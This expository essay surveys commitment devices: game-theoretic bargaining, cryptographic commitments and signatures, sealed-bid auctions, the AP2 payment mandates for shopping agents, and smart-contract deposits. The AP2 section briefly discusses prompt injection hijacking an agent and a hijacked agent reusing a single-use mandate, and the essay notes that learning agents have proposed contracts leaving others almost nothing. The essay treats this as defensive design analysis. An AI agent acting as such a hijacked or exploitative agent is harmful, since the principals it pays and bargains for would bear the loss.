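# Cryptographic commitment devices for software agents: what they can bind, and where mutual transparency goes beyond human commitment

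## What a commitment is, and how people bind themselves

A commitment device binds an actor to a course of action by making it impossible to back out or by ensuring that backing out is penalised. People use contracts, deposits and time locks for this. Cryptographic commitment devices rely at least partly on mathematics and code. Their main users are software agents, which are programs that negotiate, pay and sign on behalf of a person or organisation, known as the agent's principal. A software agent can sign a message in a way nobody else could, lock money in a program that pays out by its own rules, prove which program produced an output, or open its code to another agent before either acts. The last of these has no close human counterpart. The theory for judging these devices is older than the devices themselves and comes from the study of how people, firms and states bargain, threaten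 and promise.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines a commitment in roughly the terms above and calls it credible when other actors believe that the committed party will follow through. Because people can be deceived, a slightly stricter definition is useful, in which a commitment is credible when others have good reason to believe it. A party can be bound without being believed, and vice versa. A buyer who binds himself in secret gains nothing, because the seller haggles as before, while a buyer who only pretends to be bound may do very well until someone calls his bluff.

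People use commitments to back both threats and promises, and the lecture notes *credible commitments* point out that the two fall due at different times. Both can burden their maker, who has to carry out a threat when it fails but keep a promise when it succeeds, after the other side has done its part. By then the promiser already has what he wanted, which is why promises need so much support.

### A promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma

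Suppose two players, A and B, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by defecting whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by cooperating. This game is called the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) shows that any payoffs in the same order produce it, and that mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither player can gain by changing only their own move.

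Suppose the players can talk first, and A promises to cooperate. The promise doesn't change the payoffs, and A faces no penalty for breaking it. A still does better by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. B can work this out, and can also see that A would make the same promise while planning to break it, since A gets 5 by defecting if B believes it and cooperates. B therefore learns nothing from the promise about what A will do, even if A means it.

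Unlike a promise, a penalty changes the payoffs. If each player must pay a fine F for defecting, then defecting against a cooperator yields 5 − F and defecting against a defector yields 1 − F. Any fine above 2 makes cooperation the better move in both cases, so both players get 3 and nobody pays the fine. If only half of all defections are detected, the fine must exceed 4.

Binding A alone would make A worse off, because B would take the 5 and leave A with 0. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) analyzed a game like this and concluded that both sides must be able to make enforceable promises if they move at the same time, but that one such promise is enough if they take turns. The second mover promises to cooperate if the first does, which makes it safe for the first to cooperate. This is a conditional commitment, and it works only if the person making it can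 find out what the other has done or has bound himself to do.

### Why fewer options can be worth more

Schelling's essay is based on cases where having fewer choices helps a person, although most people would rather have more. Fewer choices can help because, as he put it, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

His example is a house sale. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows it. A range of prices would suit both of them better than no sale, so neither has a natural place to stop conceding. The buyer then makes a recorded, enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see that the buyer has made one of his own options worse, and can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

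Schelling pointed out a flaw in this arrangement. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party wins nothing. The seller then bargains with the third party instead of the buyer. The bet holds only if the third party is hard to reach, or if the buyer has made so many separate bets that buying them all out would cost too much. It therefore helps to know, for any device, who can release the person it binds and what it would take to get that release.

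### The devices people use

**Contracts and courts.** Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. Schelling explains that a company nobody could sue could hardly borrow or sign a contract, because others could not rely on its promises. A contract mostly binds money. If a builder walks off the job, a court will usually order him to pay damages, and the state will collect them. Before signing, the customer can read the terms and check the builder's assets, which matter as much as the terms because a builder with nothing to lose in a lawsuit can promise anything.

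Even when the builder is solvent, a contract never covers everything, and a judge cannot observe much of what people care about. No one can measure whether a government has really stimulated exports "as much as possible", or whether a salesman has really tried. The parties therefore base the contract on something observable, for example by paying a commission on sales instead of rewarding effort, or by stating how much lost stock will count as theft. The contract then binds them only to the observable measure, even where that differs from the conduct they wanted. Enforcement also costs money. A player who cooperates and meets a defector gets 3 less than she expected. If suing would cost her 4, she will not sue, and the other player knows this before he chooses.

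No court has that kind of power over states. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, cites the standard view in international relations that nations cannot avoid conflict indefinitely because they lack reliable ways to commit themselves to peace, even when they would prefer it. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Germany before the First World War. On one hypothesis, fear of Russia's growing power pushed Germany towards war, and a believable Russian commitment not to expand might have prevented the war.

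**Escrow and hostages.** Where courts are slow or missing, people hand over something valuable in advance. In escrow, a neutral holder keeps the money until the parties have met the agreed conditions. In the game above, each player would deposit a little more than 2, and the holder would return it only if that player had cooperated. The main attraction is that each side can check the other's deposit before acting. Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalls that ancient enemies exchanged hostages, married their sons and daughters to each other and drank wine from the same glass. Information can also serve as a hostage. A kidnapper may want to free his victim but fear that the victim will talk. If the victim does something disgraceful in front of him, each can then expose the other.

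A deposit binds a player only if it is larger than what he would gain by defecting. A stake of 2.5 keeps him cooperating if defecting would gain him 2, but not if it would gain him 3. A deposit also shifts the need for trust to the holder, who must judge correctly whether the parties kept the bargain and must not steal the money.

A person who stakes his **reputation** on a promise risks losing future business. No specific party enforces the promise, but future partners will avoid him if he cheats. Schelling stresses that others must learn both what he promised and what he did, so a reputation cannot secure a bargain whose outcome stays secret. The other side can check beforehand how he has behaved in the past and how much future business he has to lose. An insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private driver can, because it expects to deal with many later accidents.

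Suppose the same two players meet repeatedly, each round is followed by another with probability d, and one defection ends cooperation for good. Steady cooperation earns each player 3 a round. A defector earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, so defecting gains nothing as long as d is at least one half. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash described the strategy of never cooperating again after a defection in comments on a 1950 experiment, and distinguished the open-ended game from one with a fixed number of rounds. If both players know that round 100 is the last, neither has future cooperation to protect in that round, so both defect. They then have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and so on back to the start. The experiment's two players did not defect throughout their hundred rounds, and Nash pointed to the difficulty people have in reasoning back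 through so many moves. Agents that calculate better may lose this accidental protection against mutual defection.

High stakes do similar damage even when there is no last round. With d at 0.9, a player can expect nine more rounds, and cooperation is worth 2 more per round than mutual defection, so his reputation is worth 18. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 5 to 50 for a single round, he gains 47 by defecting instead of cooperating, which is more than his reputation is worth. Hammond and colleagues expect the same problem with AI agents: assurances about their day-to-day performance may not hold under the pressure to defect when a great deal is at stake.

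One partial remedy is to divide the stakes into small parts. In Schelling's illustration, two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does. If the money is due in one lump, each is tempted to let the other go first and then keep his own. They can instead take turns paying small instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment, though nothing guarantees that the last one will be paid.

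**Irreversible acts.** Some commitments need no enforcer because the alternative no longer exists. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it unusable, and firms that agree to stay out of each other's markets may have to redesign their products so that the products will not sell there. Schelling also mentions a small force of troops placed where it cannot escape, whose presence makes full resistance more likely. An investment with no other use works similarly. For example, a company that builds a plant to serve one customer makes it expensive to leave that customer. Others can see that the island has been made unusable or that the plant has been built.

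The weakness of such acts is that they are hard to make conditional on what somebody else does, which cooperation usually requires. A player who destroys his own ability to defect, but not the other player's, gets 0. Once the plant is built for one customer, that customer can demand a lower price. Such acts are also hard to undo, so the harbour stays ruined even if circumstances change.

**Delegation.** A buyer can send an agent who has authority to pay no more than $16,000, granted by a board that cannot meet again for months. The agent cannot exceed the limit, and the board cannot raise it until it meets. If the seller can see both facts, he has little reason to hold out for a higher price. Schelling considers a second version, in which a threat is turned over to an agent whose salary or business reputation depends on carrying it out, and who bears none of the other losses from doing so.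 In both versions, the other side must be able to see the terms of the agent's appointment and be confident that they will not be changed privately. The agent may also have been bribed, or may want something different from what the principal wants. A software agent is a delegate in this sense, so every commitment device it uses raises the question of what its principal can still change in secret.

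People can bind themselves with a mechanism that fixes one narrow act and carries it out without further decision. A time lock on a bank vault protects the staff, because a robber gains nothing by threatening people who cannot open it. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver had no control over the alarm or the locks. Police forces issued numbered traffic tickets that nobody could erase, so a driver could not talk an officer out of a ticket if the officer had written down the licence number before speaking to him. The Soviet Perimeter system was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership was incapacitated. Such mechanisms can be hard for outsiders to verify, because a robber can read the sign on the truck but cannot inspect the lock. A mechanism also responds only to what it can sense, so it can go ahead when its makers would have wanted it to stop.

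### Closed minds and partly readable ones

All these devices work from outside the person they bind, and none lets the other party observe how that person reaches a decision. Fines, deposits and reputations change the consequences of a choice, while the ruined harbour and the time lock remove options. Delegation gives the decision to someone else, whose reasoning the other party cannot observe either.

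A practical reason for this is that intentions have no respected witness, whereas a doctor can vouch for a person's health and an auditor for his books. Schelling also notes that it is easier to prove something true than something false. And a person cannot change a motive at will, just as he cannot choose to forget a secret. People do try to display their state of mind. In Schelling's example, a man at the door who says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 has a better chance of getting it if his eyes are bloodshot. Schelling adds in *The Art of Commitment* that it does not always help to seem rational and in control of oneself. But bloodshot eyes are weak evidence, and a good actor can fake them.

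Several authors think people's minds are less closed than this picture suggests. The economist Robert Frank argued that emotions serve as commitment devices, because someone who feels guilt at cheating, and whose face shows it, is a safer partner than someone who coolly calculates their own interest, and so gets better offers. The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality around people he called constrained maximizers, who cooperate with those they take to be similarly disposed and defect against everyone else. He assumed that they were translucent, meaning that others can read their disposition better than by guessing but without certainty.

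Whether constrained maximizers do better than plain maximizers, who always defect, depends on how well people can read each other's dispositions. Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers and the rest are plain ones. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a plain maximizer passes for a constrained one and exploits the constrained maximizer he meets. With the payoffs above, a constrained maximizer averages 1 + p − q/2 and a plain one 1 + 2q, so the constrained maximizer does better only if p is more than two and a half times q. If only a tenth of the population are constrained maximizers, p has to be more than six and a half times q. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined Gauthier's argument to allow for accidental exploitation, but still found it defective as an account of rational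 strategic choice. In his view, the argument can be argued to hold only for a single actor who enters a population of rule-followers, and not for a population in which everyone is choosing.

Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, explain cooperation without assuming a special disposition. In ordinary game theory, a player who considers switching from cooperation to defection assumes the other's choice will stay the same. Halpern and Pass let the player believe that the switch might leak and that the other player would then switch too. In their example, two firms are deciding whether to sue each other, and each must first discuss the matter with its board, which may leak the plan. If suing brings a small reward r, being sued costs p, and a leak has probability ε, then neither firm sues if pε is greater than r. When the penalty is twenty times the reward, a leak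 probability above 5% is enough.

*Translucent Players* (2016) uses α for the probability that the other side detects a switch. In the game used here, a player who expects cooperation and defects anyway gets 1 if the other detects the switch and responds, and 5 if not, or 5 − 4α on average. Cooperation brings 3, so it is the better choice only if α exceeds one half. That is a demanding figure for a face-to-face lie, and it is a minimum, because the other player must also have time to react. Halpern and Pass cite a link between deception and bodily cues such as larger pupils, which makes it plausible that people reveal something but gives no rate of detection. The required probability also rises with the temptation to defect. If defecting against a cooperator paid 50 instead of 5, α would have to be about 96%.

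Their main theorem is permissive as well. It rules out a strategy only if the strategy's best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. Cooperation can bring 3 and defection can bring as little as 1, so the theorem allows cooperation, but it also allows defection. Translucency makes cooperation a reasonable choice for players with the right beliefs, but it does not bind anyone to cooperate. It probably explains some of the trust between people who deal in person over modest sums, and much less of what happens when someone buys a house from a stranger.

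Software may not inherit even this much. Leskelä observes that humans share an evolutionary history and are strongly adapted for social coordination, so they could turn out to be better at credibility and honesty than AI systems trained independently of one another by very different methods. A program has no facial expressions to read, so it will be more transparent than a person only if someone opens its code or proves something about it.

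### Four questions for any device

A commitment device may bind a value, a sum of money, a single act or a rule of conduct, and the word "committed" alone does not specify which. The house buyer's bet puts $5,000 at risk but leaves him physically free to pay any price, whereas the vault's time lock prevents an act without putting money at risk.

*Who enforces it?* The enforcer may be a court, a holder of deposits, many future partners, a machine or nobody. An enforcer may also be able to waive the penalty, and may be willing to do so in return for payment.

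Commitments differ in who can check them. The seller in Schelling's story can look up a recorded bet, but the robber has to take the truck's sign on trust. Sometimes only an expert or a go-between can check, and the others depend on that person's word.

Commitments differ in when the other party can check them. A customer can verify a builder's escrow deposit before work starts, but learns whether the builder was honest only when the roof leaks. Even an early check can become outdated, since what someone inspected on Monday may change before it matters on Friday.

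## Signed messages and sealed values

Game theorists and cryptographers use the word "commitment" differently. In game theory, a commitment fixes an action. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for enforcement that changes people's incentives once they know about it. A cryptographic commitment scheme fixes a value, such as a number or a sentence, which the committer keeps hidden and reveals later.

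If the note in the envelope reads "I will cooperate", opening it shows that its owner wrote those words before he sealed it, but he can still defect. Even if the rules count the sealed move as the move played, A does better in the Prisoner's Dilemma by sealing "defect". The envelope also hides its contents, whereas the bet in Schelling's house sale worked only because the seller could see it. Sealing has a narrower use, which is to let two parties choose independently without a referee, even if one message arrives before the other.

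### Sealing a bid

Suppose agents A and B are bidding for the same hour on a rented machine. The higher bidder gets the hour and pays what it bid. Bids are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. If A openly sends 640, B can answer with 641.

To prevent this, A uses a hash function H, a public function that turns any message into a short string. Nobody knows how to reverse it except by guessing inputs. A picks a long random number r and sends C = H(m, r), where m is the bid. B does the same. Once each holds the other's C, they exchange m and r, and each recomputes the other's hash to check that it matches the C it received.

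The scheme must be *hiding*, meaning that C reveals nothing about m, and *binding*, meaning that the committer cannot later open C as a different value. The random r makes it hiding. Without r, B could compute H(1), H(2) and so on until one result matched A's message, which would take at most 1,000 tries. If r is 256 bits long, B would also have to guess r, which has 2^256 possible values for each bid.

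Both properties of the hash version depend on assumptions about H. Because H turns long inputs into short outputs, some pairs of inputs must share an output, so the scheme is binding only if nobody can find a useful pair. It is hiding only if H's outputs give no usable clue to its inputs.

The Pedersen scheme makes hiding unconditional. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) gives it as one way to seal auction bids. The parties agree on a group, here a large set of numbers whose products stay in the set, and on a member g. The receiver raises g to a random power to get a second number h, and announces h. The committer then sends C = g^m h^r, where m is the value being committed to and r is a secret random number.

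A toy version uses remainders after division by 23, with g = 2 and h = 8. The value 1 stands for "cooperate" and 0 for "defect". Sealing 1 with r = 1 gives 2 × 8 = 16. Sealing 0 with r = 5 gives 8^5 = 32,768, which also leaves a remainder of 16. A receiver who sees 16 cannot tell which move was sealed, however powerful their computer, because exactly one r fits each possible m.

The committer might try to exploit the same fact by sealing "cooperate" and later opening 16 as "defect". To find the second r, he needs to know which power of 2 gives 8. This exponent, called a discrete logarithm, is easy to find here, but nobody knows a feasible way to find it in groups of the size used in practice. Anyone who had two openings, (m, r) and (m′, r′), could calculate it as (m − m′)/(r′ − r), with the division done modulo the size of the group. Binding therefore holds only against a committer with limited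 computing power. It also fails if the committer chooses h himself, because he would then know the exponent.

No scheme can make both properties unconditional. If C is compatible with every value, a second opening exists, and a committer with unlimited computing power could find it.

A commitment scheme that is both hiding and binding can still let a rival base his bid on a sealed bid he cannot read. If A and B use the same h and A sends g^640 h^r, B can multiply it by g and submit the result as his own bid without knowing the amount. Once A reveals 640 and r, B reveals 641 and the same r, and wins by 1. Cryptographers call such a scheme malleable. Ferreira and Weinberg note that the Pedersen scheme has this flaw and that combining it with a suitable signature scheme removes it.

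### What a signature proves

A digital signature links a message to a key. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. The signer uses the secret key to compute a tag for the message, and anyone with the public key can check the tag. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails. The recipient therefore knows which key signed the message, and the signer cannot plausibly deny signing it, a property called non-repudiation. But a thief who has the secret key can produce equally valid signatures, and some outside record must connect the key to a person or company.

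Signatures are especially good at exposing double-dealing. Suppose A signs a message promising B sole use of machine 7 at noon on Friday, and another promising the same to C. Each message looks honest by itself, but together they prove that A's key was used to sign two promises that A cannot both keep. A third party can verify this without trusting B or C. The promises have to be specific enough to conflict, and B and C have to compare them. If they compare them only on Friday afternoon, it is too late to prevent one of them from losing the promised hour.

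A signed promise to cooperate, like a spoken one, doesn't change the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But if A signs the promise, B can prove that A made it, and if the players also sign their moves, B can prove that A broke it. B must still take this proof to someone who can punish A, such as a court, the holder of a deposit or A's future customers. A smaller fine is enough to deter defection when B can prove every breach, and good evidence may make it worth bringing a lawsuit that would otherwise have cost B more than it recovered.

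Punishment also has to affect the principal behind the key, because an agent whose key has a bad reputation can easily create a new one and return under it. Sun and colleagues consider identity checks an impractical solution for software agents, which can create multiple identities more easily than people can.

### Refusing to open

Binding means that the committer cannot open the commitment C as a different value, but it does not force the committer to open C at all. When parties exchange openings over a network, one arrives first, and anyone who has not yet opened can read it before deciding whether to continue.

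In the auction for the machine, suppose B bids under three names and seals 400, 650 and 900. A opens 640. B then opens 400 and 650, claims that the third bidder has lost its connection, and pays 650 instead of 900. Ferreira and Weinberg consider how the rules could handle a missing bid. If the auction waits for it, anyone can freeze the sale by sealing a bid and disappearing. Starting again is unfair to the bidders who have already revealed their bids. Counting the missing bid as zero keeps the sale moving but lets B choose which of his bids to open after seeing A's.

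One remedy is a deposit that bidders lose if they fail to open a bid. In the example, B saves 250 by keeping silent, so a deposit of 300 would have stopped him. But if A had bid 1 and B had sealed bids of 2 and 1,000, silence would have saved B 998. A deposit that deters B whatever A bids must therefore be nearly as large as the highest possible bid. Honest bidders must also tie up that much money, and they lose it if their connection really fails.

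Timed release prevents the committer from refusing to open the commitment. He encrypts m and r so that anyone can recover them after, say, an hour of computing. Each decryption step needs the result of the one before, so using many machines at once does not speed it up, but a faster processor does. A rival whose processor is three times as fast can read the bid after twenty minutes. Somebody has to do the computing, and the committer has to prove that the encrypted file contains a real opening. Alternatively, several outsiders can each hold part of a decryption key and publish their parts at a fixed time. This takes less computing and releases the bids at a more precise time, but if enough of the outsiders collude, they can read the bids early, and if enough of them fail to publish, nobody can read the bids.

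### The auctioneer who invents a rival

The same trick is more tempting for an auctioneer, who can see everyone's bids. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder can safely state what the item is worth to him, because his bid affects whether he wins but not what he pays. In an example from *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020), a bidder offers $100, wins, and has to pay $99. He cannot tell whether somebody else bid $99 or the auctioneer made the figure up. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

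They call a departure from the rules safe if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. An auction is credible if no safe departure pays the auctioneer more than following the rules. Their main result is a trilemma for auctions that maximise the seller's revenue and charge only the winner. Such an auction can have two of these properties but not all three: each bidder bids just once, truthful bidding is always the best strategy, and the auction is credible.

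The second-price auction is not credible, for the reason just given. In a first-price auction the winner pays his own bid, so the auctioneer has nothing to inflate, but each bidder has to guess how far below his true value to bid. In an ascending auction, a bidder stays in until the price reaches his value, and an auctioneer who invents a higher bid risks driving out the last real bidder and being left with the item. But the price may take many rounds to settle, and Ferreira and Weinberg point out that an auction for an online advertisement must finish before the page loads. Large advertising exchanges have moved from second-price to first-price auctions because their customers wanted to see that the rules were being followed.

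The trilemma assumes that the bidders' values are independent draws from the same well-behaved distribution and that the auctioneer talks to each bidder in private. If everyone announced bids publicly and at the same time, the auctioneer could not invent one afterwards. Credibility can also be harder to achieve than the trilemma suggests. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even the best first-price auction stops being credible when the seller has private information about her own costs.

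Ferreira and Weinberg add sealed bids. In the first round, every bidder sends the auctioneer a commitment, and the auctioneer forwards all the commitments to all the bidders. In the second round, the bidders open their commitments, and the auctioneer forwards the openings. The auctioneer can still invent bidders but has to choose their bids before seeing any real ones.

This is not enough, because the auctioneer can refuse to open a sealed bid. Suppose there is one real buyer, who values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. An honest auctioneer with a minimum price of 1 earns 1. A dishonest one seals a fake bid of 2 and waits to see the buyer's bid. If the buyer bid 2, the auctioneer opens the fake bid, and the buyer, who wins the tie, pays 2. If the buyer bid 1, the auctioneer leaves the fake bid sealed and collects 1. The dishonest auctioneer therefore earns 1.5 on average.

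Now suppose that anyone who leaves a bid sealed must pay a fine of 1 to the winner. When the buyer has bid 1, the seller earns nothing whether she opens the fake bid and loses the sale, or keeps it sealed, collects 1 and pays the fine. She still gets 2 when the buyer has bid 2, so her average falls to 1, the same as for honest selling. The fine has to go to the winner because the seller is also the auctioneer, and would otherwise be paying herself.

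The required fine depends on how buyers' values are distributed. If the values have a known maximum, a fine just above it always works. Ferreira and Weinberg prove that a fine equal to the seller's best minimum price is enough for any number of bidders if the distribution has no long tail of very high values. The exact condition is a monotone hazard rate, which means that as the price rises, each small increase drives away at least as large a share of the remaining buyers as the one before.

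For some heavier-tailed distributions, no fine is large enough to deter cheating. Suppose the chance that the buyer's value exceeds x is 1/x for every x above 1. An honest seller then earns 1 on average, whatever minimum price she sets. A dishonest seller seals a series of fake bids, each enormously higher than the last. If the real bid is below all of them, as it nearly always is, she opens every fake bid and loses the sale but pays no fine. If the real bid is higher, she opens only the fake bids below it, and the buyer pays the highest of those. By setting the lowest fake bid high enough, she makes fines very unlikely. With ten fake bids, she expects to take in at least 9.9 and to pay at most 0.1 in fines. If the fine is raised, she can respond by starting the series at a higher bid.

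This example assumes no upper limit on how much a buyer might value the item, so it has little bearing on selling a used car, where a large fine would work. Collecting the fines is the more practical difficulty, because the winner can count the unopened bids and work out what he is owed, but the bidders who owe it may not exist. Someone must therefore be able to make the seller pay, which in practice means holding her money beforehand. The result also depends on the seller being unable to break the commitment scheme, since otherwise she could seal a 2 and open it as a 1. Schlegel and Sun (2025) observe in *Conditional Recall* that an auctioneer who could verifiably forget the losing bids would also be unable to exploit them.

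Any go-between who deals with each party separately faces a similar temptation. Sun and colleagues describe a mediator who vouches for other agents' settings. The mediator can take a bribe to misreport them, because no single agent could prove the lie.

### Mandates for shopping agents

Payment companies have begun to design signed messages for agents that buy things. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The first version, which *Agents of Commerce* describes, had three signed documents called mandates, one each for the user's intent, the shopping cart and the payment. In 2026 Google handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in, and published version 0.2. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, the body is also drawing on Mastercard's Verifiable Intent.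 Mastercard developed it with Google, as Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, points out, so it is not quite a rival to AP2.

Version 0.2 has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card or account, and goes to the companies that handle the money. An example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* shows how they work when the user is away. The user wants a particular pair of sneakers for no more than $200. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code rather than a language model, displays these limits, and the user approves them. The resulting open mandates last one hour and include the agent's public key so no other agent can use them. The agent finds the sneakers at $199, and the merchant signs the cart. The agent then signs closed mandates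 that contain a hash of that cart, and the merchant and the payment companies check them against the user's limits.

The payment companies see the hash but not necessarily the cart. Someone could try to recover the cart's contents by hashing every plausible order, much as B could hash all thousand bids. AP2 therefore requires either a signature method that includes randomness or an added random value, which serves the same purpose as r.

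An open mandate permits a purchase but does not oblige the user to buy anything. It does make it hard for him to claim falsely later that he set a limit of $100. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also allows the agent's provider to sign with its own key instead of the user's. That is weaker evidence, because the signature proves only what the provider claims the user approved.

The mandates restrict the agent more firmly because other parties check the limits before any money moves. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks a language model, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent may still choose a bad seller or a poor pair of sneakers, but it cannot pay $500 for them if the payment companies check the limits.

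A hijacked agent might, however, use one open mandate to approve two purchases. The rules forbid an agent to present a mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected, but a hijacked agent may ignore them. The payment companies may reject overlapping mandates, though the specification does not require them to. Two closed mandates under one single-use permission would be clear proof that the agent had cheated, but both orders may have shipped by then.

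The merchant's signature fixes the items and the price and signals that the merchant will fulfil the order. If no parcel arrives, the buyer can show the card company the signed cart and signed receipts. AP2 leaves the dispute for others to settle.

The spending cap resembles the price limit on Schelling's buying agent, but it has much less force in bargaining. The cap is in the payment mandate, which a merchant that does not process its own payments need not see. This keeps the merchant from simply charging the maximum, but the agent would have to reveal the cap to use it as an argument for a lower price. Even then, the merchant would have little reason to treat the cap as final, because the shopper can sign a higher limit in a few seconds, whereas Schelling's agent answered to a board that could not meet for months.

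## Deposits and self-executing contracts

A deposit binds more tightly than a spending limit because the depositor has already handed over the money. The parties can trust a person or company to hold it in escrow, or they can trust a smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain (a shared ledger that many independent computers keep in identical copies). The program holds the money, and its rules determine who gets it back.

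### How the money gets locked

Suppose agents A and B each promise to give the other an hour of computing time tomorrow. Each would like to receive an hour without giving one, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means delivering the hour. They decide to back their promises with deposits of 2.5 each.

A publishes the program by sending it to the network in a signed message called a transaction. Every computer on the network stores the program at the same address. B can study the rules, including the deposit sizes, deadlines and refund conditions, before risking any money. The network stores the program in a compiled form that people find hard to read, so B also has to check that the readable version A supplies compiles to the stored one.

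Each party then signs a transaction that moves 2.5 from its own account to the program's account. Whoever holds the secret key to an ordinary account can spend its money, but the program's account has no key. Money leaves it only when the program's instructions send it, so A cannot take its deposit back just by signing a transaction.

A smart contract runs only when somebody sends a transaction that calls it and pays a fee, so somebody must do this after the deadline. A computer called the block producer puts the transaction in order with others and publishes them together as a block. The other computers on the network run the same instructions on the same records and reject the block if their results differ. If the conditions for A's refund hold, the ledger records a transfer of 2.5 from the contract's account to A's. The payment does not require the consent of a party that loses its deposit,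 and that party cannot stop it without controlling a large part of the network.

This makes enforcement cheap. A player who would have had to spend 4 on a lawsuit to recover 3 now pays only a transaction fee. It also makes the deal rigid. If A's machine burns down and B is willing to release A, they can cancel only if the program includes a way to do so. Some programs give an administrator a key that can pause payments or replace the rules. Whoever holds that key can release a party, as the third party in Schelling's house sale could release the buyer from his bet, so B should check for such a key before paying in.

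### How large the deposit must be, and who must sign

Let d be the deposit that a defector forfeits, and suppose the program pays it to the other player. Against a cooperator, defecting brings 5 − d and cooperating brings 3, so cooperation is better once d exceeds 2. Against a defector, defecting brings 1, because the two forfeits cancel out, and cooperating brings d, so any d above 1 is enough. A deposit above 2 therefore makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. With d at 2.5, the game becomes:

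| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **A defects** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

The program could also destroy the forfeited money. The threshold is still 2, but a cooperator who meets a defector then gets 0 instead of 2.5. Compensation treats the victim better, but it means each player stands to gain 2.5 by getting the other falsely convicted. If the evidence is unreliable, destroying the money may be wiser.

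Some bargains need no deposit. If A and B want to swap two digital tokens, the program can hold both tokens and then release both or neither, so neither party can defect. Deposits are for actions the program cannot carry out itself, such as running a job on someone's machine.

The contract should take effect only after both players have made their deposits, because binding A alone would let B exploit it. The program should hold the first deposit and return it if the second does not arrive in time. Signing is then safe, because a player who signs gets 3 if the other signs too, and otherwise the same 1 as before.

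Players can also offer to pay each other for cooperating, which economists call making side payments. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) cites Jackson and Wilkie's (2005) result that side payments will not bring about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each player commits to them unilaterally.

The game used here shows why. Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2.5 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 3, while a lone defector gets only 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Neither player gains by defecting under these promises, but A can gain by making a different promise. A commits to hand back anything B pays, which cancels B's promise, and to pay B 1.1 if B cooperates while A defects. A can now defect and still expect B to cooperate, since B gets 1.1 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. A then gets 5 − 1.1 = 3.9. B could do the same to A. Their combined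 payoff can never exceed 6, so whatever the two have promised, at least one of them gets 3 or less and would do better to rewrite its promise.

Requiring both signatures solves this problem, because each player sees the full list of payments before agreeing and neither can add to it afterwards. The terms can still be unfair. A could propose that both cooperate and that B pay A 1.9. B would get 1.1, which is still more than the 1 it gets with no contract. Sun and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with learning agents, one agent learned to propose contracts that left the others almost none of the gains. The players also might not sign. Tewolde and colleagues note that if each player expects the other to reject the contract and defect, neither gains by accepting it.

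### Where the lock gives way

B may not know what else A stands to gain by defecting. If a rival of B secretly pays A 3 to defect, A gets 5 + 3 − 2.5 = 5.5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so the deposit would have to exceed 5 to deter A. The program controls only what the parties have deposited, so it cannot seize A's other property as a court could. Sun and colleagues warn that monitoring and penalties work badly when cheating occasionally yields an enormous gain, and cite $20 million in losses from commitments with such payoffs.

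The blockchain's computers can check what its own ledger records, but not whether A's machine ran B's job. For that, the contract needs an oracle, a source that reports outside facts to it. The contract pays out on the oracle's report even if the report is false. Suppose the oracle is wrong with probability e, whichever move a player made. A cooperator then loses the deposit d with probability e, and a defector loses it with probability 1 − e. The expected penalty for defecting is (1 − 2e)d, which has to exceed 2, so no deposit is large enough if the oracle is wrong at least half the time. If one report in ten is wrong, the deposit must exceed 2.5, and cooperators lose about 0.25 per game on average if the program destroys forfeited deposits.

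An oracle can also lie for money. If forfeited deposits go to the victim, A would pay almost 2.5 for a false report against B. The parties can require the oracle to post a deposit too, or take a majority vote of several oracles so that a cheat must bribe most of them. Both remedies need a way to tell who lied, which was the original problem. For some facts, such as the result of a stated computation, a mathematical proof can replace the oracle.

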